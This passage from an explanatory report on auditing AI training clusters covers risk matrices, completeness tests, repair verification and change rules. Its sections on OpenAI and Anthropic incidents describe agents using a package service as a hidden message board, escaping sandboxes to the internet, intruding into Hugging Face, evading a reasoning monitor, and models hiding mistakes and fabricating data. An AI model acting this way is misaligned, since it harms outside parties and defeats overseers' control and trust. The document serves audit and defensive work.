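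The two values add up to 0.75 for both of these risks, and among all risks with that sum, every medium one has a smaller expected harm than every low one. Cox concluded that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because picking at random would do better. Risks to training clusters probably follow roughly this pattern, since disk failures happen daily and do little harm, while the theft of a frontier model would be rare and ruinous.

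Cox also objected to using the ratings to divide a budget, because they leave out what each repair costs and how much risk it removes. A separate package service might reduce the risk in four medium-rated entries for less money than repairing one high-rated entry.

AI agents make it riskier to score weaknesses one at a time. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face warns that agents can combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into attack paths that separate assessments may not reveal. For example, three entries that each score 4 could together let an agent escape the cluster.

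### What to use in place of a single score

Cox recommended using risk matrices with caution and clearly explaining the judgements behind them, but he did not call for abandoning them. Defenders can add that a matrix lets engineers and executives sort 300 risks in an afternoon and mainly serves to start a discussion. They can also point out that nobody has data on how often states steal model weights, so a figure such as "0.7% a year" would be a guess presented as a measurement.

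This is a good defence for routine risks. An operator that ranks two kinds of disk failure in the wrong order loses a little money and will notice. The defence is less convincing for the theft of weights, where a "1" for likelihood is also a guess and doesn't show how unsure the person who chose it was.

A range shows the uncertainty. If the operator's advisers put the yearly likelihood of a theft between 0.1% and 5%, and the harm between $500 million and $10 billion, the expected loss is between $500,000 and $500 million a year. Even a range this wide can settle some decisions. A control that costs $100,000 a year and would prevent half of such thefts is worth buying even at the bottom of the range. If the control cost $20 million a year, the operator would have to narrow the range before deciding, and could ask which of the advisers' assumptions affect it most.

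Scenarios cover attacks that combine several weaknesses. The team writes out a complete attack step by step. For example, a job reaches the package service, takes it over, gets online and finds a password that someone has left on a public website. For each step, the team lists the register entries that make it possible and the control that should stop it. A control that is the only obstacle in five scenarios deserves more attention than its score alone would justify. The method's weakness is that it covers only attacks the team can imagine.

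Catastrophic harm needs separate treatment because ten small losses can add up to the same expected loss as one huge one, yet a company can recover from the small losses and can't get a stolen model back. An operator can put every entry above a certain impact on a separate list, whatever its likelihood, and require senior executives to review each one. The list has to stay short, or the executives will start skimming it. They still need the estimated ranges to decide how much to spend.

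### Testing whether the register is complete

An auditor who checks 60 entries and finds them all accurate still doesn't know whether any risks are missing from the register. To test for completeness, the auditor has to start from other records and check whether the risks in them appear in the register.

For the example cluster, the auditor could collect every security incident, outage, failed test and serious alert from the past six months and draw a random sample of 40. For each, the auditor identifies the underlying weakness and looks for a register entry that covers it. Suppose 31 have an entry. For five others, someone recorded a sensible reason for not opening one, such as a duplicate alert. The remaining four have neither, and each is a finding about the register.

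The sample should include outages because misuse can look like a malfunction at first. If a service fails under heavy load, the team that restores it may never ask who caused the load. The sample should also include penetration test results, because testers often report a minor weakness that didn't help them reach their own objective but would help a different attacker.

The date each risk was added to the register matters as much as the entry itself. If a risk was listed before an incident, the operator had foreseen it, and the auditor can ask why the controls failed. An entry added soon after an incident shows that the operator learns from events, while one added the week before an audit mainly shows that the operator was preparing for the audit.

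Interviews can reveal weaknesses that appear in no written record. The auditor can ask engineers which problems with the cluster worry them but aren't being fixed, and whom they have told. If three engineers name the same problem and it isn't in the register, the process for adding entries has probably failed. Engineers may not know that they can add entries, or may expect to become the owner of whatever they report.

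An auditor who uses both records and interviews can also roughly estimate how many weaknesses both have missed, using the capture-recapture method from biology. Suppose the auditor finds 30 weaknesses in the records and 20 in interviews, with 12 appearing in both. The interviews revealed 12 of the 30 weaknesses in the records, or 40%. If they reveal 40% of all weaknesses, the total is about 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The auditor has found 38 of these, so about 12 remain unknown. This estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, which is rarely quite true. It is probably too low, because engineers remember the problems that caused incidents, and those problems are also more likely to be in the records.

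### OpenAI's chronology of May to July 2026

OpenAI has published enough about the events before the Hugging Face intrusion to show how the test would work. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The last column shows what an auditor with access to the company's records would look for.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reports | What the auditor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving one another messages on an internal package service | An entry on jobs communicating through shared services |
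| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an internal team notices an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | An entry within days, with harm to outsiders in its rating |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop | A raised rating, and a signed acceptance if the evaluation continues |
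| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocks the service offline. Responders find signs of an administrator-level takeover | A link from the outage to the earlier entry |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume after repairs | A decision about the remaining risk by someone with authority over it |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Whether the register already described this kind of harm |

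The responders to the 27 June alert worked out that agents were using the package service as an improvised message board. Eight days later, according to the same report, the detection and response leaders handling the July outage did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. The team that had seen signs of it in late May had not made them aware of it either. With a working register, the leaders should have been able to look up the package service and find what others in the company already knew.

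The repairs of 5 and 6 July also show why a register has to describe risks rather than flaws. Responders removed a shared login, blocked the route they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. On a vulnerability list, the issue could have appeared resolved. On 8 July the agents were online again, and by the next day they were exploiting a separate flaw that nobody had known about. An entry giving the cause as "sandboxes depend on a service that also has internet access" would have remained open throughout, because the sandboxes still depended on the rebuilt service and it still had internet access.

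OpenAI concedes part of the criticism. The technical report states that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could" and lists weaknesses in escalating early warnings among the incident's causes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the technical report shows the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

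Hindsight does make those signals easier to pick out. A company that runs very large numbers of agents presumably gets many odd alerts that lead nowhere, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar ones it investigated that spring. But the completeness test is only whether staff who saw a model on the internet without permission made a record that others could find. It was reasonable to expect that of them on 26 May, even if they couldn't have predicted the intrusion in July.

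An entry in the register might not have prevented the intrusion. Someone could have rated the risk 2 × 2 and left the entry unread, or a senior executive could have accepted the risk and let the evaluations resume. But the executive would at least have had a record of that decision to sign. The advice of 27 June had the effect of accepting the risk, because the evaluation continued, but it came from on-call staff, and the people who might be harmed were outside the company. OpenAI has since said that it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

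The chronology doesn't show whether OpenAI kept a risk register for its research systems. It also doesn't show whether the observations of late May led to an entry, how anyone rated it, or who decided that the remaining risk was tolerable on 7 July. An outsider cannot tell whether the company had a good register that nobody consulted, a register with a gap in it, or no register, and each would require a different repair.

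### California's lawsuit and the 80 incidents

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta had served the company with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

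The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, broke its internal policies, and refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. No court has ruled on any of these claims, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports.

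OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In a statement to the Associated Press for *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. He described most of the incidents as low-level, with limited impact, according to 韓's Chinese-language report, *OpenAI被指隱瞞80宗事故 遭加州控告漠視公眾安全*.

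The state has used the figure of 80 in two ways. The complaint refers to losses of control during testing. A statement from Bonta's office, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", which sounds considerably worse. A case in which a model left its sandbox, loaded a public web page and stopped there would fit the first description much better than the second. IBTimes UK notes that the company itself reported these cases, and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

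It would also be a mistake to compare the 80 with the six cases that OpenAI published in September, which CBS News covered in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Those cases involved models that hid mistakes and made up data, according to *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026), so they may not overlap with losses of control at all. OpenAI also explained how it would report such cases in future. This disclosure process informs the public about selected events after they happen, but it doesn't give each underlying risk an owner, a decision and a due date.

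If the figure is right, an auditor would want the full list of incidents, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and would trace each one to an entry in the register. The 80 incidents would not necessarily need 80 entries, since dozens could have the same cause. If 30 of them led to one entry, and its rating rose as they accumulated, the auditor would be reassured about how the company tracks risk, though not about its sandboxes. A rating that had never changed would be much more concerning. The auditor could not run this test properly with only the published cases, because an incident missing from the register may also be missing from the published list.

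## Tracking repairs and proving they were made

Once a finding is recorded, the operator has to fix it and somebody has to check the fix. One such finding from the example cluster was that, for three of 40 exports of model weights, the requester and the approver were the same engineer using two accounts.

### One finding from opening to recheck

The auditor opens the finding on 2 March and attaches the three export records. The operator names the head of storage as the finding's owner because that person can order and pay for changes to the approval software.

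The owner starts by looking for the cause, which is that the software counts accounts when it should count people. Deleting the engineer's second account would take five minutes but leave another duplicate, because the list of approvers has 14 accounts for 12 people. The owner also has to trace where the three exports went, because fixing the software won't recover a stolen checkpoint.

The repair will take three weeks. Until then, a member of the security team compares the names on each request with staff records before the export leaves. The operator also needs to keep evidence of this compensating control. If the operator made five exports in those weeks, the auditor should expect five signed records of the check.

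On 24 March, engineers install a version of the software that ties every approval to a staff number. Someone who did not work on the change then retests it on the live system. The tester repeats the original attempt with two accounts, then tries an account created that morning and the emergency account. The tester also confirms that two real people can still export a file. The chief security officer signs off on the result, because the owner wants the finding closed and so shouldn't approve the retest.

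In June, the internal audit team repeats the test, and it does so again whenever the approval software changes.

An operator could say at several points along the way that it had "closed" the finding. The word can cover four different claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who may supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket is closed | A status in the tracking system | Anyone who can edit the ticket |
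| The repair is made | The change record, and the new setting on the live system | The engineer who made the change |
| The repair is verified | A repeat of the failed test, with variations and results | Someone who did not make the change, and for severe findings someone outside the company |
| The repair lasts | Later retests, and records of how the control has worked since | Internal audit or an outside auditor, with automated checks in between |

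Proving that a repair lasts takes a long time if the only evidence is records of normal use. The rule failed in three of the original 40 exports, or 7.5%. If nothing had changed, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* further exports would be 0.925^*n*, which first drops below 5% at 39 exports. At the old pace of 40 exports in six months, the auditor would wait nearly half a year before the log alone was good evidence. A direct test gives an answer the same afternoon, but only for the routes that the tester tries.

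A repair can also sit in source code for months without protecting people who use released versions. Many programs that run websites include Brotli, a compression library developed by Google. Its programmers corrected an error in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security flaw, according to a Reuters report relayed by Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). They did not release a new version at the time. OpenAI later found that attackers could use the error to run their own code, and corrected versions came out on 21 October, eight months after the repair.

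OpenAI's repair in early July 2026 would probably have passed a quick retest. OpenAI's technical report lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, hours after the rebuilt package service came online. A tester who saw the same refusals that afternoon could have signed off the finding in good faith, but agents were on the internet again about 35 hours after those attempts. The retest needed to last for days and use an attacker about as capable as the agents and free to try any route.

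### Plans of action and repair deadlines

US federal agencies and their cloud suppliers track repairs in a plan of action and milestones. Each line lists a weakness, its owner, the resources needed for the repair, the intermediate steps and a completion date. For the export finding, the milestones might be "duplicate accounts removed, 6 March", "new version installed, 24 March" and "independent retest passed, 27 March". Every weakness in the plan is supposed to be repaired, whereas a risk register can include risks that nobody plans to remove.

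FedRAMP's template keeps the original detection date and records changes to milestones separately, so a supplier can't make a late repair look punctual by overwriting the date. The template also has fields for exceptions, where a supplier can ask to lower a rating, declare a finding a false positive, or explain that a repair would break the service. An auditor should read these entries closely, because each can take an item off the overdue list without a repair.

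Historically, FedRAMP gave suppliers 30 days from discovery to repair a high-risk flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one. In 2025 it published a standard that sorts flaws by how likely they are to be exploitable, whether they are reachable from the internet and how much harm an attack would cause. This standard suits a training cluster better, because a moderate flaw in the one service that connects the sandboxes to the outside deserves attention long before a more severe flaw on an isolated test machine.

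Critics of fixed deadlines object that attackers need less than 30 days, and the Brotli flaw supports their objection. Corrected versions of Node.js, a program that runs many web servers, came out on 21 October. According to Diario TI, researchers at the security company Imperva reported the next day that they had run their own code on an official version without the fix. An operator that used its full 30 days would have left the flaw open for 29 days after the researchers had shown how to exploit it. A published repair also shows everyone where the weakness was. But these were researchers rather than criminals, and one flaw does not establish how quickly attackers typically act.

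Shorter deadlines would not help with flaws the operator doesn't know about, because a deadline starts only when the operator learns of the flaw. Some of the flaws that OpenAI's agents used in July were unknown to everyone else, so no deadline had started for them.

Defenders reply that the deadlines apply to the permanent repair, and that compensating controls protect the system until then. An operator can disconnect the faulty service, filter its traffic or monitor it closely. Operators of training clusters often have good reasons to wait, since a firmware update may mean restarting 12,500 servers in the middle of a run.

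A compensating control is an acceptable substitute for a repair when it is independent of the flaw and somebody has tested it. A separate firewall that blocks all outside traffic from the package service would qualify, but a new rule inside the service would not, because an intruder who controls the service can remove the rule.

The surest interim protection is to stop the training run. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. At the price assumed earlier, a pause of that length on the example cluster would waste 26.4 million dollars of computing time, so an operator will usually look for a cheaper measure first. The auditor then has to check that this measure works.

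### Why closure rates mislead

Suppose two operators each start the year with 100 findings. Operator A closes 95 on time, but the five still open are ways someone could copy the weights. Operator B closes 80, and the 20 still open are missing signatures and outdated documents. A board that saw only the closure rates would think A had done better, even though A's open findings are more serious.

This pattern is normal because teams close easy findings first. The average time to close has the same fault, because it leaves out findings that are still open. If A closed its 95 findings in an average of 20 days, it can report that figure even though the five paths to the weights have been open for 210 days.

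Four other measures would show the difference.

| Measure | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Median age of open severe findings | 210 days | None open |
| Closed findings that recurred within a year | 12 of 95 | 2 of 80 |
| Closed severe findings that someone independent retested | 4 of 15 | 18 of 20 |
| Extensions granted | 11 | 3 |

The age of open severe findings is probably the most useful of these, but an operator can make it look better by downgrading a finding or by closing it and opening a new one. The auditor should therefore count age from when the weakness was first detected and list every lowered rating. Recurrence shows which repairs fixed one instance of a weakness but not its cause, though an operator that never retests will report very little of it.

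Extensions are harder to interpret. An operator that grants none may be finishing repairs on time, or its engineers may be closing tickets before the work is done to avoid asking for an extension. Eleven extensions for one finding are also much worse than one extension for each of eleven findings, though the total is the same.

The US Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, offers a public example of independent tracking. Its inspector general evaluates the department's unclassified cybersecurity every year, and the published reports follow up on recommendations from earlier years. The public versions omit site names and technical details. The inspector general's count of closed recommendations is more credible than a site's own because the inspector general does not make the repairs. But the total doesn't show whether an open recommendation concerns a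 supercomputer's management network or a small office's paperwork.

AI developers have no equivalent yearly record. Two of them published repair programmes in August 2026, and both have since released enough information to check some of their promises against results.

### Anthropic's repairs

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner had built the evaluations and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, describes the response. The company paused its cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks and software a model practises on. It built a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, and it moved high-risk internal evaluations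 to stronger sandboxes.

Anthropic also said that some reinforcement learning environments were still waiting for human review and others for an improved monitor. Keeping unrepaired environments out of use is a good interim protection, since nobody has to judge whether a half-finished repair is safe enough.

Anthropic set the clearest rule for closing a finding in an earlier effort. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and pass a new certification before it could enter another training run. The company also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic doesn't say what the criteria were, so an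 outsider can't tell how hard they were to meet.

The weak point was the dismissal of findings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false positives, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Wrong dismissals raise any closure rate just as repairs do. An auditor could draw 60 dismissed warnings at random and have a different reviewer judge them without seeing the first verdict.

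Anthropic later reported that its first search for incidents had been incomplete. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but had missed another set in which models also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

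Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude, the company's own model, reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This is much better than the first search, but rediscovering four incidents is a small test. By the formula for clean samples, a method that misses up to 53% of incidents could still find all four reasonably often. The true miss rate may be even higher, because the people who designed the search already knew what those four looked like. Planting some disguised examples among the transcripts would give a fairer estimate.

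Anthropic also tested its new monitors on the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the incidents reliably. A second set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this failed retest, which shows that the repair is still open.

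Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer analysis it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Disconnecting the evaluations from the internet repairs the operational cause but does not change the models. In a simulated replication, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though Anthropic cautions that simulation results may not carry over to the real world. A repair register would list the two causes separately, each with its own owner, and only the operational one would be near closure.

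### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI published its programme in stages. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it said it now required stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written code. It had also designed network controls so that one compromised job or service would not by itself open a way to the internet. A significant number of jobs involving Astra, its most capable model at the time, remained paused until engineers had moved them to the new environments.

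The technical report of 26 August contains a longer plan of action that is harder to use. It lists six groups of measures under the heading "Changes made", but much of the work was unfinished. For example, OpenAI was still developing a tool for stopping evaluations across the company, and its new protocol for signs of misalignment "will" define who may stop a run. The report gives no completion dates or named owners for the measures. OpenAI may have both internally, but without seeing them, an outsider cannot tell which repairs are late.

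Other promises were precise enough to test. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they were supposed to pause the activity.

The company also claimed that its new monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a monitor tuned on one incident should catch that incident. OpenAI said in a post the same day that it had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved.

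An auditor has a reason to keep checking the monitoring, because someone will eventually propose reducing the computing power it uses. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watched.

### The gap of 20 September

On 20 September, a different gap let an OpenAI training run reach the internet. This was an unplanned test of the August repairs, and some parts of them worked better than others.

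The monitors detected the behaviour in under 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards, according to Diario TI. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether it was meant to stop at all. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that they ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI classed the alert as severe, that delay was about five times as long as its August rule allowed.

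Whether the September gap also shows a failed repair depends on the wording of the original finding. If the finding was "agents can reach the internet through the package service", the repair may have held, because the September gap was elsewhere. If it was "a model in a sandbox can reach the internet", the weakness had returned within weeks. The broader wording seems right, because OpenAI had promised controls that would survive a single failure, and in this environment one gap was enough to let a model reach the internet. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access.

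The September gap probably remained because the search was incomplete. After July, OpenAI cut many of its training systems' connections but kept some for measurements, logging and authentication. It later had teams of its own AI agents attack these environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the services that still had limited internet access. So the September gap was one of several weaknesses that the August work had missed.

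The second search was far larger. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes using the company's strongest models to test the boundaries, and Diario TI reports that the agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on. That is encouraging, though it may only mean that these particular agents had run out of attacks to try. In its summary, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says only that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity" from the monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that were difficult to exploit, or routes that a monitor would notice, where safety depends on someone stopping the run in time.

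OpenAI resumed this training on 1 October. In November it reported that it had a working stop system called Control Room. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article in the Russian outlet The Insider, explains that the software running a model requests permission from Control Room before producing output. After a decision to stop, output ends within 35 seconds. The models also stop if Control Room fails. This safeguard already covered frontier research and was due to reach other research within days.

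This appears to fulfill the August promise of a faster way to stop evaluations. But most of the September delay came after a person had seen the alert, and a faster switch does not help someone who is unsure whether to use it. Control Room may reduce that problem, since a monitor can trigger a stop by itself. An auditor could test the whole chain by staging a harmless escape in a running job, without warning the staff on duty, and timing how long the model keeps producing output. The auditor could also compare the jobs registered with Control Room against the accelerators in use, to find any job running outside it.

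### Which repairs outsiders have checked

Outsiders have examined the incidents much more closely than the repairs. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate its understanding of the July intrusion. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently investigated how the models had behaved. Neither task was a retest of the new sandboxes or network controls. OpenAI says its remediation went through its internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is somewhat removed from the engineers, but it belongs to the organisation that promised the repairs.

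METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot. According to a Reuters account relayed by Diario TI, they reported several new vulnerabilities on 22 October, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

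In the terms of the table above, OpenAI has claimed that these repairs are made, but nobody outside the company has shown that they are verified. The claim covers only production safeguards, so it leaves open whether any weaknesses that affected only research systems were repaired. Public records do support a smaller part of OpenAI's account, showing that Brotli released a correction and that Node.js credited OpenAI's researchers with reporting the flaw.

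OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now continuously attacks its own containment and requires a safety review before a model moves to its next stage. Continuous testing is the right kind of evidence that a repair lasts, but OpenAI made the repairs, runs the tests and reports the results itself.

Anthropic has agreed to an independent METR investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The investigation's stated subject is the four incidents, so it is unclear whether it will include retesting the repairs. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar notes that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers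 suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic's later tests are a partial answer, since its new live monitors recognise those incidents when it replays them. The tests don't show how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar incident. METR could find out by staging one that Anthropic's engineers have not seen. At OpenAI, METR could start by trying again to hide those hundreds of actions.

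## When a new training run changes the risks

Suppose an auditor finishes a full audit of the example cluster in January and gives a favourable opinion. By December the operator has used the cluster for several more training runs, and a customer wants to know whether the opinion covers the model now in training. A short argument suggests that it doesn't:

1. An audit opinion holds only for the system that the auditor examined.
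2. A new training run can change the cluster's assets, software, connections or attackers.
3. Training runs begin more often than yearly audits.
4. So a yearly opinion alone does not cover most training runs.

Some training runs change very little, so the argument supports only a modest conclusion. A reader cannot tell from a yearly audit opinion whether it still applies to a particular run.

### Testing the premises

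An audit opinion rests on dozens of separate results that go out of date at different speeds, but the first premise treats it as a single thing. A wall inspected in January is still there in December. Under the SL5 draft, ordinary employees are rescreened every 18 months, so one vetting result can stay valid through several training runs.

An auditor's judgement can become outdated even if the facts behind it haven't changed. A wall that would delay a burglar for ten minutes may be adequate for a model that no foreign state wants, but inadequate for a successor that a foreign state does want. The auditor doesn't have to measure the wall again, but does have to judge whether it is adequate against the new attacker.

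The second premise is easy to defend. A new run produces new weights, which may be worth more than the old ones, and usually involves a new version of the training code. The run may also need a service that earlier runs never used. If the model can act, it is a potential attacker inside the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson add that the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could try to get in, keeps growing as operators add hardware, software, models and agents that interact with one another. Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure. The draft cites a fall of "more than 1,000" since 2018 but gives no unit, so the figure shows only the direction of the change.

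Guo and Tomlinson object to snapshot audits because of frequent updates, storage spread across many systems, and models that keep learning. The last problem is the most serious, because even an audit finished on the morning a run began can go out of date as the model learns. They recommend "verification by design", in which the builders of a data centre include tests and compliance checks from the earliest stages so that the centre can report results in real time. They don't say how often each check should run.

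OpenAI's releases give a rough measure of pace for the third premise. The company released five frontier models between 5 February and 3 September 2026, with an average of seven and a half weeks between releases. At that rate, it would release about seven a year.

The risks changed over the same months. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open unprecedented ones. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical, and it confirmed that rating on 1 September. The company's latest SOC 2 period had ended on 30 June, less than six weeks before the August finding.

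The labels probably overstate how precisely anyone measured this rise. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution and had been planning since December 2025 as though new models could pose a High risk.

Releases also don't correspond one-to-one with training runs. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning runs. GPT-6.1 Astra needed protection on the cluster during training even though the public will never use it. One long run can also supply several releases. Counting releases probably underestimates the number of runs, since developers also train models for research, but outsiders can't check.

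The pace of releases may also slow. TechCrunch's coverage of OpenAI's proposals reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic described as unrelated to any security incident. Even if OpenAI's pace halved, it would still make three or four releases between yearly audits.

The best objection to the argument is that, even if all three premises are true, nobody has to rely on the yearly opinion alone when automated checks run every day. These checks can keep many results current, but they only compare each setting with its approved value. In January, the approved settings let training jobs reach the package service, which is fairly harmless while the jobs execute only code that the operator supplies. When a reinforcement learning run starts in May, the same setting lets a model reach the service. Every daily check would still pass because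 the setting hasn't changed, so somebody has to notice that the approved value is now wrong.

### What existing frameworks count as a change

ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes or undergoes a significant change. The organisation decides which changes are significant. Its certifier typically visits once a year, so it might not examine a decision made in May until the following January.

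SP 800-53 requires the operator to analyse the security impact of a change before making it. Its moderate and high baselines also require a check afterwards that the affected controls still work. The standard requires continuous monitoring too, but leaves blanks for what the operator monitors and how often.

Both frameworks have the same weakness on a training cluster. Administrators normally treat a training run as a job submitted to the system rather than a change to it. The servers, scheduler and storage may be identical before and after a reinforcement learning run starts, so an operator could honestly record that the system hadn't changed and skip the impact analysis. An overlay could fix this by defining the start of certain runs, such as those in which the model can execute code, as a change.

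FedRAMP, the US government's cloud programme, has the most detailed rules on significant changes. According to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Significant Change Categories*, it uses the definition in NIST's SP 800-37, which covers any change likely to "substantively affect" a system's security or privacy. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts these changes into types. Cloud suppliers have been able to adopt the rules since 4 July 2026, and those with existing certifications must follow them from January 2027, subject to grace periods.

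| Type of change | What the supplier must do | Examples in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | No notice | Adding capacity, ordinary patches, updating firewall rules |
| Adaptive | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing government data to new services |
| Transformative | Give notice 30 and again 10 business days before starting, then after finishing and after verifying the change | Replacing the management systems, moving large amounts of government data to another data centre, training on government data |
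| Change of certification class | Undergo a new assessment | None given |

The supplier decides the type of each change and must record the decision for FedRAMP to inspect. Each notice includes an impact analysis and the approver's name. Before a transformative change, the supplier should bring in an outside assessor, but only for security decisions that need human judgement.

These rules replace a system that required suppliers to ask permission. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes that requirement as historically one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services. Customers now get more information after the fact. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that suppliers must also file quarterly reports listing accepted vulnerabilities, transformative changes and incidents.

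An operator who copied these categories for a training cluster would need to rewrite the examples. Updating a firewall rule is routine for a cloud service that does it many times a day, but in a cluster that confines a model, one new rule could open the kind of route out that the auditor spent a month looking for. Adding a model counts as an adaptive change, so notice could arrive as late as two weeks after the model started work. Transformative changes have the opposite problem, because their notice period of 30 business days (six weeks) would take up most of the average gap between OpenAI's releases.

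### One cluster, three runs

The example cluster shows how much of an audit still applies when the training run changes. In January the cluster is pretraining a model on a fixed dataset. The model predicts text and takes no actions, so the main dangers are theft of the weights, tampering with the data and sabotage of the run.

In May the operator starts a reinforcement learning run on the same machines. The model now writes and executes code in sandboxes, and the jobs use the package service, the job scheduler and the results store. Less obviously, the cluster repeatedly copies the latest weights from the training process to the servers where the model acts, so complete or nearly complete copies now exist in places the January auditor had no reason to check.

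In October the operator begins training a more capable model across two buildings in different cities. The new building has its own landlord, guards and technicians, and attackers could also target the link between the sites.

| Result of the January audit | When reinforcement learning starts | When training spreads to two sites |
|---|---|---|
| The building keeps intruders out | Carries over | Judge against stronger attackers, and audit the new building |
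| The operator has vetted staff with access | Carries over | Check the new site's staff and contractors |
| All 12,500 servers run approved firmware | Repeat the automated check | Repeat it at both sites, with a new inventory |
| One person cannot export the weights | Keep the result for storage, and test the new copies | Retest at both sites, including the movement of disks |
| The list of routes out of the cluster is complete | Redo | Redo, including the link |
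| The limit on outbound data works | Retest with the new traffic | Recalculate, and apply the limit where data leave the pair of sites |
| Penetration testers failed to get the dummy checkpoint out | Repeat from inside a training job | Repeat with an attacker as capable as the new model |

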